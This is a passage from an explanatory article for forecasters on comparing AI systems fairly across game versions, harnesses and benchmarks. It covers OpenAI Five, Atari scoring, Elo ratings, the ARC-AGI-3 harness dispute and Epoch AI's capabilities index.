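A new agent may beat an old one because its developer had more computers or gave it easier access to the game. A fair comparison of algorithms has to hold at least six things equal.

| Resource | What OpenAI Five had | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | About 770 petaflop/s-days before its match against the world champions | More training usually makes an agent stronger |
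| Game experience | About 45,000 years of play against itself | An algorithm may need less practice but more calculation |
| Human data | Only records of which items people usually buy | Recorded matches can teach an agent good strategies |
| Hand-written rules | Rules for buying items and improving abilities, among other things | The programmers make some of the decisions |
| Observations | Values taken directly from the game | Reading a screen is an extra task |
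| Reaction time | 217 milliseconds on average | Quick reactions can win fights without better strategy |

A petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second for a day. The 770 figure covers only the machines that adjusted the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. Most of the rest went on running the games and choosing the agent's actions in them. A rival system whose figure covered everything would look much less efficient than OpenAI Five even if the two had cost the same.

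It may be impossible to hold both compute and experience equal, because an algorithm that calculates for longer before each action will play fewer games on the same computers. The question's author should choose one of the two as the main limit. This would be experience for the earlier question about sample efficiency, and compute for a question about what a lab can afford.

Comparing how much experience algorithms had also requires a unit, such as years of play or number of matches. If a match lasts 45 minutes, 45,000 years of play is about 530 million matches. If a patch shortened matches to 30 minutes, the same number of years would contain 50% more matches.

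The conditions also affect comparisons with people. According to Berner and colleagues, people typically take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, and probably longer during a match. OpenAI Five also received all its information at once, while a person has to click on different parts of the map to see them. Berner and colleagues didn't think these differences seriously biased the comparison, but they didn't test it without them.

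### OpenAI Five's record

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. Both teams had to choose from 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the rules banned four items that let a player control several units at once. Earlier matches had used different rules and different versions of the game.

| Date | Opponent | Patch | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
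| 5 August 2018 | A team of commentators | 7.16 | Several couriers per team | Won 2, lost 1 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Two professional teams at The International | 7.19 | One courier, heroes chosen in advance | Lost 2 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 7.19 and 7.20 | Heroes chosen in various ways | Won 4 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 7.21d | Each side chose its heroes | Won 2 |

Couriers carry items to the heroes, so having several makes it easier to keep fighting. OpenAI moved to a single courier for The International, the game's annual world championship, and described this as removing the last major restriction on what most professionals considered real Dota. A third party also chose the heroes. The agent's two losses came with a new patch, stricter rules and stronger opponents, so the results alone can't show how much each mattered.

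OpenAI's *OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions* (2019) attributes the improvement by April to eight times as much training compute. This is plausible, since OpenAI had kept training the same agent for most of that time. But the patch had changed twice more, and OpenAI had dropped one hero, Lich, because patch 7.20 had changed his abilities so much.

After the match, OpenAI let the public play against the agent for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. In 3,140 of its wins, the human players quit before the end. Excluding those games, its win rate was 99.0%. Anyone could sign up to play, so these figures can't be compared directly with a win rate against professionals.

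A forecaster also can't assume that an agent trained with 17 heroes would do as well with all of the game's heroes. Berner and colleagues found that increasing the number of heroes to 80 slowed early learning by only about 20%. But when OpenAI tried to prepare an agent with 25 heroes for the April match, it reached only about the 95th percentile of players on the added heroes and was improving too slowly to reach professional level in time. A question about beating the world champions should specify which heroes the players may use.

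### Rerun

Starting in May 2019, Berner and colleagues spent about two months training a second agent, Rerun, from scratch, using only the final versions of the game, network and training code. Rerun needed about 150 petaflop/s-days, less than a fifth of the 820 that OpenAI Five had used by the time OpenAI switched it off. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. The team then stopped training, although they thought Rerun would have kept improving.

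This result means that beating OpenAI Five isn't enough to show that a new algorithm is better. OpenAI had already used its own algorithm and a fifth of the compute to train Rerun, which won 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. If a rival lab had produced the same result in 2020, many people would have called it a breakthrough in algorithms. A new algorithm should be compared with a freshly trained agent like Rerun.

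Rerun had several advantages over OpenAI Five. Its settings came from ten months of trial and error, and the 150 petaflop/s-days don't include the compute used to find them. It also trained only on the final version of Dota, which OpenAI Five had played for just the last two and a half weeks of its training. Berner and colleagues concluded that repeated surgery had left OpenAI Five on a lower plateau than an agent trained from scratch could reach. Nobody has measured how much each advantage contributed.

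The main objection to retraining is the time it takes. Berner and colleagues estimated that starting again after each of their 20 major changes would have taken 40 months instead of ten. But a forecasting project needs to retrain only once, on the version named in its question, rather than after every patch.

### Scores relative to a human player

In games that award points, a patch may change how many points each achievement earns. Researchers often deal with this by calculating a human-normalised score:

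score = (agent − random) / (human − random).

"Random" is the average score of a program that presses buttons at random, so a result of 0% matches random play and 100% matches the human baseline. If random play earns 100 points, a person earns 1,100 and an agent earns 2,100, the agent's result is (2,100 − 100)/(1,100 − 100), or 200%.

Suppose a patch doubles all the points. Random play, human play and the agent now score 200, 2,200 and 4,200 points, and the agent's normalized score is still 200%. But the normalized score stays the same only if the tester measures random and human play again. With the old baselines, the same agent would appear to score 410%.

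Measuring again doesn't help if a patch affects people and agents differently. If the new version runs faster, the person's result might fall from 1,100 points to 600 while the agent still earns 2,100. The agent's percentage score would double to 400% even though its play hadn't improved. A tester should report the raw results next to the percentage.

The choice of human baseline matters even more. If the world record is 10,100 points, the agent that scored 200% against an ordinary player scores 20% against the record holder. It could count as "superhuman" by the first comparison but clearly not by the second.

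### How the Atari tests changed

Games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, were the standard test of reinforcement learning for years. Researchers ran them in the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program play dozens of the games. The way researchers tested agents changed, even though the games stayed the same. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed how far their methods had diverged and introduced a new version of the software.

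One of its main changes was "sticky actions". An Atari game normally responds the same way to the same sequence of buttons, so an agent can do well by memorising a sequence. With sticky actions, there is a 25% chance at each step that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of using the new one. A memorised sequence that needs 20 button changes at exact moments then has only a 0.3% chance of making them all on time, so the agent has to react to what is happening in the game.

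Scores from before sticky actions were introduced are not comparable with later ones, even for the same game. The usual human baseline also predates sticky actions, so an agent that plays with them and is compared with that baseline faces a difficulty that the human player didn't. The new version of the software also supports different modes of the same game, so researchers can train an agent in one mode and test it in another.

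Toromanoff and colleagues (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, argued that the human baseline was far too low. When they converted the human world records in 58 games to human-normalised scores, the median was about 4,400% and the mean about 99,300%. DeepMind's Rainbow, one of the leading systems of the time, had a median of 200% and a mean of 800%. By the usual standard it was twice as good as a person, but it scored far below the world record in most games.

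The large gap between the mean and the median shows another weakness of these scores. In a game where the human baseline is barely better than random play, the formula divides by a very small number, so a modest improvement can add thousands of percentage points to the score. A few such games can determine the mean.

Toromanoff and colleagues recommended using world records as the baseline and capping each game's score at 200%. *GDI* (2021) adopted both ideas and proposed that an algorithm whose mean score passed 100% had reached or surpassed the highest human level. That standard is too lenient, because an agent that scored 200% in 30 of 57 games and 0% in the other 27 would have a mean of 105%. A question about beating the best people at Atari should require the agent to break the record in a minimum number of games.

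World records also change. Toromanoff and colleagues could find no records for three of their 61 games, while *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) provided them for all 57 games in the most common set. People can break records after a question opens, so the question writer should save the list of records on the day the question opens. For most forecasting questions, giving two results, one against an ordinary player and one against the record, is more useful than arguing over which counts as "human level".

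### Elo ratings and shared opponents

Dota has no useful score apart from who won. For such games, testers can use Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings depends on how often one beats the other:

difference = 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the stronger player's share of wins. Winning 75% of games is worth about 191 points and winning 90% about 382. These are the log-odds of winning, multiplied by a constant.

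Ratings make it possible to compare agents that have never played each other. Suppose an old agent beats a particular opponent in 75% of games on the old version, and a new agent beats the same opponent in 90% of games on the new version. The new agent appears to be 191 rating points stronger, so it should win about 75% of games against the old one.

This conclusion requires the opponent to be equally strong on both versions. Elo ratings measure only differences between players, so the tester has to check the opponent's strength against something outside the comparison, usually human players. Suppose the opponent is a program that won half its games against a group of people on the old version but only 36% against the same people on the new one. It has lost 100 points relative to them, so the new agent's advantage over the old agent is only about 91 points, equivalent to winning 63% of games.

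The human players also need time to learn the new version. If they play on the day of the patch, they will be unusually weak and the program will look stronger than it is. If they come back a year later, they may have become better players in general. A reasonable compromise is to test a mixed group of experienced players a few weeks after each patch.

The estimate is also less precise than it looks. The 95% interval for the apparent 191-point gap runs from about 50 to 330 with 100 games for each pair of players, and from about 150 to 235 with 1,000 games each. Neither interval accounts for a change in the opponent's strength, which is the equivalent of link error here.

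The same SG Esports players faced OpenAI Five twice on patch 7.19 and twice on 7.20, which could have helped compare results across the two patches. But the agent won all four games, and a perfect win rate, like a perfect benchmark score, has infinite log-odds, so the results set no upper limit on its advantage on either patch.

#### OpenAI's ratings of its own agents

Berner and colleagues used TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo, to track their agent during training. A difference of about 8.3 points meant the stronger agent would win 80% of games. They kept 83 reference agents with fixed ratings, from 0 for random play to 254 for the version that beat OG.

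All the agents had to play on one version of Dota. The team updated the old agents' code so that they could run on it, but an agent that had trained on that version still had an advantage. Berner and colleagues acknowledged that this inflated newer agents' ratings. Most of the reference agents also came from OpenAI Five's own training, so they may have shared weaknesses. Another lab's agent could exploit one and get a high rating without being especially good against people.

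OpenAI ran into the same difficulty when it reported that the April 2019 agent won 99.9% of games against the version from The International. In a footnote, it said the result was biased towards the newer agent because both agents played on the current patch, but that it had no other way to compare agents trained on different versions. This directly answers Lagerros and Goldhaber's question.

The bias probably doesn't explain the whole result. A win rate of 99.9% corresponds to a difference of about 1,200 Elo points. Even if the patches had weakened the older agent by 200 points, the newer one would still be expected to win 99.7% of games on equal terms.

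Someone with a working copy of the old game could get a better estimate by playing the match on both patches. If the newer agent won 90% of games on the new patch and 75% on the old one, and each agent played best on its own patch, the difference in skill would be between 191 and 382 Elo points. This range is wide, but calculating it doesn't require guessing how much each agent gains from playing on its own patch.

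### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Harnesses affect scores in games too. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 puzzle games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls and the goal.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)<sup>2</sup>.

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 actions scores 1%. Later levels count for more. An agent can gain a little for beating the human baseline on a level, but its total can't exceed 100%.

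The human baseline also needs a precise definition. *ARC-AGI-3* defines it in one place as the upper-median result among the people who completed a level, and in another as the second-best first attempt. If the upper-median person needed 25 actions and the second-best person needed 20, an agent that needed 25 would score 100% under the upper-median definition and 64% under the second-best definition. Neither definition accounts for people who failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored only 48% on the 25 public games.

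#### The dispute over the harness

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize gave all models the same short prompt and no tools, because it wanted to measure the models rather than the ingenuity of the people who wrote software around them. This concern was reasonable, since on a variant of one game Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The harness seemed to contain strategies that suited particular games, much like the hand-written rules in OpenAI Five.

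In July OpenAI objected to the official harness discarding the model's private reasoning after every action, which meant the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it (compaction). On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

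ARC Prize's objection to the Duke harness doesn't apply to these settings, because they contain no advice about the games and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. OpenAI Five also carried a memory from one step to the next, and a test that erased that memory after every action would have been a poor measure of its skill at Dota.

ARC Prize then began to report results under two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between actions and uses compaction for long games. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the 55 games that it uses for commercial models, with six settings for how much the model reasons:

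| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two usually quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, changing the harness changes the score by 36 to 81 percentage points. The better harness was also cheaper at every setting.

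OpenAI put the 99.9% score in its launch announcement. Many reports, including TNW's earlier coverage, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Under that harness, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

#### Which score a question should name

A question about which developer has the best model, or how much models have improved since the benchmark came out, should name the Standard harness. Developers' adapters may differ in quality, so a comparison of models run with different adapters is partly a comparison of the adapters.

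The Provider Adapter is the better choice for a question about whether AI can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people, because a model that does this with general-purpose memory features has the ability. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. However, the run cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers at most about $18 per game on average. A question about economic usefulness would therefore also need a spending limit.

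An older question may not specify a harness, for example "Will any model score 90% on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard by the end of 2026?" The ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page now includes results from both harnesses, so Astra's results could support either "Yes" or "No". The case for "Yes" is that *ARC-AGI-3* always allowed models to use whatever their developers had built behind the programming interface. But *ARC-AGI-3* also promised the same setup for every model, and forecasters in March would have expected that. For a question written then, the Standard score is the fairer basis for an answer, unless the rules allowed any harness.

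### A protocol for two algorithms and two versions

1. Save working copies of both versions of the game, with their rules and restrictions. Save the code for both algorithms as well.
2. Set the same limits for both algorithms on compute or game experience, and on the time spent tuning their settings. Fix the human data, hand-written rules, observations, memory and reaction time too.
3. Train each algorithm from scratch on each version, which produces four kinds of agent. Repeat each training run several times. In small early experiments, Berner and colleagues found that identical runs differed by about two TrueSkill points, enough for one agent to win about 58% of games against another through luck in training.
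4. On each version, have the agents from the two algorithms play at least 1,000 games against each other. Add games against several outside opponents in case one agent has merely found a weakness in the other. For a single-player game, compare raw scores and human-normalised scores, with new human and random baselines for each version.
5. Report the difference between the algorithms separately for each version. If the new algorithm wins 80% of games on the new version and 75% on the old, it is better on both, by about 241 and 191 Elo points. If it wins on one version and loses on the other, no overall ranking is justified, and the question should resolve according to the version it names.
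6. If nobody can retrain the old algorithm, use its saved agent and several shared opponents. Test those opponents against the same group of people on both versions, adjust for any change in their strength, and widen the interval to include the uncertainty in that adjustment.

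## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks released several years apart can differ so much in difficulty that no model gets a useful score on both. GPT-2 would score 0% on FrontierMath, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a large 2019 version of the Winograd test. A chain of other benchmarks can still connect the two, as long as some models have taken both benchmarks in each neighbouring pair.

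Epoch AI uses this idea in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each AI model a single number for its general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original method. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, paid for that work, though the index is an independent product according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index is useful to forecasters because a milestone stated on it doesn't depend on any one benchmark staying in use.

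### Capability, difficulty and slope

The index relies on item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and the difficulty of tests on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

Capability is a property of the AI model, while difficulty and slope are properties of the benchmark. The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases. In the log-odds used earlier for bridge models, the formula is a straight line, with the log-odds of the expected score equal to the slope times the difference between capability and difficulty.

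Nobody knows these values in advance, so a program estimates them all together by searching for the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. This works only because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks.

Suppose model A took only test X, model C took only test Y, and both scored 50%. Model B took both tests and scored 80% on X and 20% on Y. The log-odds of B's scores are 1.39 and −1.39, so if both tests have a slope of 0.1, B is 13.9 points above the difficulty of X and 13.9 points below the difficulty of Y. Test Y is therefore 27.7 points harder than X, and C is 27.7 points more capable than A, although A and C never took the same test.

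A bad score in the middle of the chain affects the estimate for every model beyond it. If B had trained on some of Y's tasks and scored 35% on Y instead of 20%, Y would look easier than it is, and the estimate for C would fall by 7.7 points. No single score has nearly that much influence in the real index, but a benchmark that only a few models have taken is open to the same kind of error.

### Why the scale needs two anchors

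The recorded scores can't determine the numbers on the scale, because different numbers can give the same expected scores. If a model has a capability of 150 and a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, then 0.1 × (150 − 140) is 1, which gives an expected score of 73%. Adding 1,000 to both the capability and the difficulty leaves their difference at 10, so the expected score stays the same. Doubling both and halving the slope also gives 73%, since 0.05 × (300 − 280) is 1.

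The zero point and unit size of a temperature scale are also arbitrary, and the Celsius scale fixes them by setting the freezing point of water at 0 and the boiling point at 100. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and every other value is relative to those two models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that absolute values are meaningless by themselves, that the scale has no maximum, and that Epoch AI may revisit the anchors.

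Ho and colleagues had used a different convention, setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. That difference of 0.84 corresponds to 20 points on the index, so one of their units equals about 24 points. GPT-4, at 1.60 on their scale, is at about 125 on the index.

### How well one number fits the scores

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of what a complete table would contain. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models do little to connect the benchmarks. They then chose the values that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores.

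The formula accounted for about 86% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.86), and its predictions typically missed by about ten percentage points (mean squared error 0.0098). A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% worked just as well as the S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues also repeated the calculation 100 times, dropping a random group of benchmarks each time. The estimated yearly progress of the best models was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis.

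Some of the formula's prediction errors followed a pattern by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, it underestimated the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and overestimated that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. They also cite an analysis by Burnham, which found that two components explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. One was roughly general capability, and the other, which he called "Claudiness", was a profile of strong programming and weaker vision and mathematics.

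#### Predicting time horizons

A capability of 2.65 means little to most readers, so Ho and colleagues related their scale to METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models METR had measured and checked it on the others. The result was

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58),

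with an R² of 0.85. For GPT-5 this gives about three hours. The time horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 points on the index, which agrees well with Epoch AI's own rule of thumb of 5 points per doubling when it launched the index.

Single benchmarks were usually worse predictors. The median R² for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62, and GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so its predictions were worse than using the average. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, so that figure may well be luck.

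A fit of 0.85 is less impressive than it looks. Newer models are better at almost everything, so any two measures that rise with release date will agree closely across models from several years. The formula is also riskier to use outside the range of models it was fitted to. A time horizon of eight hours corresponds to a capability of 2.91, or about 156 on the index, while the strongest model in Ho and colleagues' list of notable models has 2.65. The formula is a reasonable way to explain an index value to a reader, but a question about time horizons should use measured horizons.

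### The Bayesian version

Epoch AI has since replaced the least-squares calculation with a Bayesian one, which estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. *Alexander Barry*, Epoch AI's profile of the statistician who leads work on the index, lists a report on the change dated 4 November 2026. The stated reasons are better-justified estimates of uncertainty and the ability to compare models directly.

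The formula for the expected score is the same. The program starts by treating every capability or difficulty within a very wide range as equally likely, then narrows the range using only the benchmark scores. It doesn't use a model's developer, release date or training compute. It produces many "draws", each a complete set of values that is plausible given the scores. In every draw, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that the two anchors are at 130 and 150. A model's published value is the average over all draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

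Actual scores scatter around the expected score, and the program estimates the amount of scatter separately for each benchmark. It assumes the scatter shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. If scores on a benchmark typically differ from the expected score by ten percentage points when it is 50%, they differ by six when it is 90% and by two when it is 99%.

To enter the index, a model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. This excludes models for which the benchmarks provide almost no information, but it could also delay the entry of a very strong model. A new system that scored above 90% on nearly everything would have no index value until testers had run it on enough harder benchmarks. A question that depends on the index should therefore leave several months between the last eligible release date and the resolution date.

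Epoch AI fixes the anchors' values, so the anchors have no interval. Uncertainty generally grows with distance from them. In Epoch AI's table of September 2026, GPT-5 Pro scores 150.3, with an interval of 148.9 to 152.5, while Meta's small LLaMA-7B from 2023 scores 96.0, with an interval of 85.6 to 103.4. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, which is 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, but each has an interval about six points wide.

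An error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty can move both models' scores together, so overlapping intervals don't show how likely it is that one model is ahead. With the Bayesian version, a resolver can calculate the share of draws in which Fable 5 is above GPT-5.5 Pro. If the question writer wants "ahead" to mean more than a higher average, the question can require the model to be ahead in, say, at least 80% of the draws.

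### Converting a milestone from one benchmark to another

Once two benchmarks are on the scale, anyone can convert a score on one into an expected score on the other. Epoch AI publishes the difficulty and slope of ARC-AGI, the original set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, in which a model writes programs to solve unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08.

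Suppose that a question asks when a model will score 75% on ARC-AGI, and testers have stopped running ARC-AGI.

1. The log-odds of 75% are ln(0.75 / 0.25), or 1.10.
2. Dividing by ARC-AGI's slope gives 1.10 / 0.21 = 5.2, so the model has to be 5.2 points above the benchmark's difficulty.
3. The equivalent index value is 145.4 + 5.2, or about 150.6, slightly above GPT-5.
4. On WeirdML, such a model has expected log-odds of 0.08 × 5.2 = 0.42, which corresponds to a score of about 60%.

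The same steps convert other thresholds:

| ARC-AGI score | Index value | Expected WeirdML score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 145.4 | 50% |
| 75% | 150.6 | 60% |
| 90% | 155.9 | 70% |
| 95% | 159.4 | 75% |

The slopes also show how long each benchmark is likely to stay useful. A model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, the rise would take about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

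When benchmark scores are converted back to index values, the same difference in scores produces a larger difference on the index if the benchmark's slope is shallow. Scoring 50% instead of 60% on WeirdML lowers a model's index value by about five points, or more than four months of progress at the recent pace. Scoring 65% instead of 75% on ARC-AGI lowers it by only 2.3 points. The steeper benchmark therefore gives a more precise estimate of a model's index value, provided that its scores are no noisier and the model's ability is near the benchmark's difficulty.

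The 60% is an average, so individual models at that level of the index will score above or below it. Epoch AI likewise warns that the shaded bands on its charts show uncertainty about the expected score, not the range in which a particular model will fall. If the typical error of ten percentage points in Ho and colleagues' data also applies to WeirdML, a model at 150.6 could easily score 50% or 70%. The conversion is good enough to choose a comparable threshold for a new question, but on its own it is poor evidence that a particular model would have scored 75% on ARC-AGI.

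### Objections to a single scale

#### One number for many skills

An Epoch AI table from autumn 2025 contains an example of what the index leaves out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a large reasoning budget had an index value of 139.22, and GPT-5 nano on its medium setting had 139.23. But on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, Claude scored 58% and GPT-5 nano scored 74%. If a question about that exam had been converted through the index, the two models would have counted as equal.

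The main argument for combining benchmarks into a single number is that they mostly rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. However, Epoch AI acknowledges that a wide range of release dates inflates these correlations, since a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test. Forecasters usually care about a few rival models released within a few months of each other, and the correlations will be lower for those.

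Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, the mathematics index keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and recalculates each model's capability from its mathematics scores alone. A model rated 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well at mathematics as a typical model rated 160 overall, but less well in other areas.

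These versions suit questions about which of two models is better at mathematics, but not questions about how fast AI is improving at it. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in each domain, so every domain appears to improve at the same overall pace. If models had improved twice as much at programming as at mathematics between those two releases, both indexes would still show a gain of 20 points.

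#### New benchmarks look too hard

When a benchmark is new, most models score close to zero, where the curve is nearly flat. Suppose a model at 150 on the index scores 2% and a model at 155 scores 3%. The curve through those two scores has a slope of 0.083 and a difficulty of 197. If the stronger model had scored 4%, the slope would be 0.143 and the difficulty 177. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, solving one more task therefore lowers the estimated difficulty by almost 20 points, or about 17 months of progress at the recent pace.

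Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high for this reason, and the error bars on them are wide. A forecaster who used such an estimate to predict when models will reach 50% would tend to predict too late a date. It is safer to wait until several models have scored above about 20% before converting a milestone to or from a new benchmark.

Faulty tasks cause a related error at the top of the score range. Under the formula, a good enough model will approach 100%, so the program will treat points lost to unsolvable tasks as a sign of limited capability or a shallow slope.

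#### Popularity comes back

The index was attractive because it doesn't depend on any single benchmark staying popular. But Epoch AI still has to choose the benchmarks, and it looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and "widely used". A test that few models have taken can't be linked to the others, so the index also depends on which tests researchers and developers use. If they all moved from mathematics to office work, the index would gradually come to measure office work, and a skill that nobody tests would never affect it.

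The scale also depends on arbitrary choices about what counts as one benchmark. Ho and colleagues point out that their method would effectively double a benchmark's weight if someone split it into two halves of similar difficulty, even though the questions and answers were the same. Standard item response theory avoids this by using the result on each question. Those results aren't public for many benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues used average scores to include more benchmarks.

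Developers also choose which scores to publish. Epoch AI responds that it runs some benchmarks itself and collects results for others from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. It acknowledges that a developer can still train a model to do well on popular tests and so get a value that is too high.

Ho and colleagues looked for that effect in 19 benchmarks from 2024 or later, comparing those on which at least one of eight large developers had published a score with those on which none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks that developers reported, equal to about three index points or two and a half months of progress. This difference could be chance, because random divisions of the benchmarks produced one at least as large in 10% to 37% of cases, depending on the anchor. With so few benchmarks, the comparison could also have missed a real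 effect of moderate size.

The index reduces the problem that Lagerros and Goldhaber described but doesn't remove it. Losing one benchmark now changes an index value slightly instead of leaving the question without an answer. Ho and colleagues' experiment with random groups of benchmarks suggests that losing a few tests matters little, but it can't reveal a bias that all the popular tests share.

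### Index editions

Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds new results, so a model's value may change even if nobody has retested it. An index edition is an index as published on a given date, with its benchmarks, weights and scale. Ho and colleagues used 38 benchmarks, Epoch AI's autumn 2025 edition used 39, and a later one used 41.

Between two editions the change may be small. An Epoch AI table with data up to December 2025 has o1 at 142.3, and the table of September 2026 has it at 142.7. At 14 points a year, 0.4 points is about ten days of progress. The differences from the autumn 2025 edition are larger:

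| Model | Autumn 2025 (highest value listed) | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.69 | 126.19 | +0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (anchor) | 130.00 | 130.00 | 0 |
| o1 | 140.83 | 142.67 | +1.84 |
| o3 | 144.25 | 147.06 | +2.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.50 | 146.93 | +4.43 |
| GPT-5 (anchor) | 150.00 | 150.00 | 0 |

Part of the reason is probably a change in what counts as a model. The autumn edition gave a model a separate value for each reasoning setting. Aigazine, a news site, reports that Epoch AI later began using each model's best result across all settings. That would help models whose best setting differs from one benchmark to another.

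Rankings changed too. In the autumn edition Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a point below OpenAI's o4-mini, and in September 2026 it was half a point above. A question about which model had the higher index value would have resolved differently under the two editions.

Question writers should also specify whose index they mean. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has its own version, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so Anthropic's values aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

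#### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is more exposed to such changes, because it averages benchmark scores without first estimating how hard each benchmark is. For example, if an index is the plain average of ten tests and its publisher replaces a saturated test on which a model scores 94% with a new one on which it scores 34%, the model's index value falls by six points even though the model hasn't changed.

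Artificial Analysis made several such replacements in 2026:

- Version 4.0 dropped three popular tests that models had largely mastered. GPT-5.2 led with 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.
- In version 4.1, from 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the weights.
- In version 4.2, from 4 September, Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond as saturated, added two tests, and gave more weight to tests with private tasks.
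- Version 4.3 followed within days. Artificial Analysis moved to a new release of the programming test Terminal-Bench and replaced a banking test with one on automating office work.

GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on an earlier scale, but Artificial Analysis gave it 53 on version 4.3, where it tied for first with Claude Fable 5.1. A question asking whether any model would reach 60 by the end of 2026 could therefore have resolved "Yes" on the earlier scale but remained open on the new one.

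Equal scores from different versions are just as misleading. GPT-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.0, and Claude Opus 5 scored 51 on version 4.3. In a single edition of Epoch AI's index, Opus 5 is more than eight points ahead of GPT-5.2, which is about seven months of progress. Artificial Analysis described versions 4.2 and 4.3 as steps towards a version 5, and Sebastian Raschka's gallery of model designs already uses the category weights of version 5.0.

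These changes make sense for a firm that wants to help customers choose between current models. They cause trouble only for people who have used one of the firm's numbers in a forecasting question.

### Wording that avoids a fixed number

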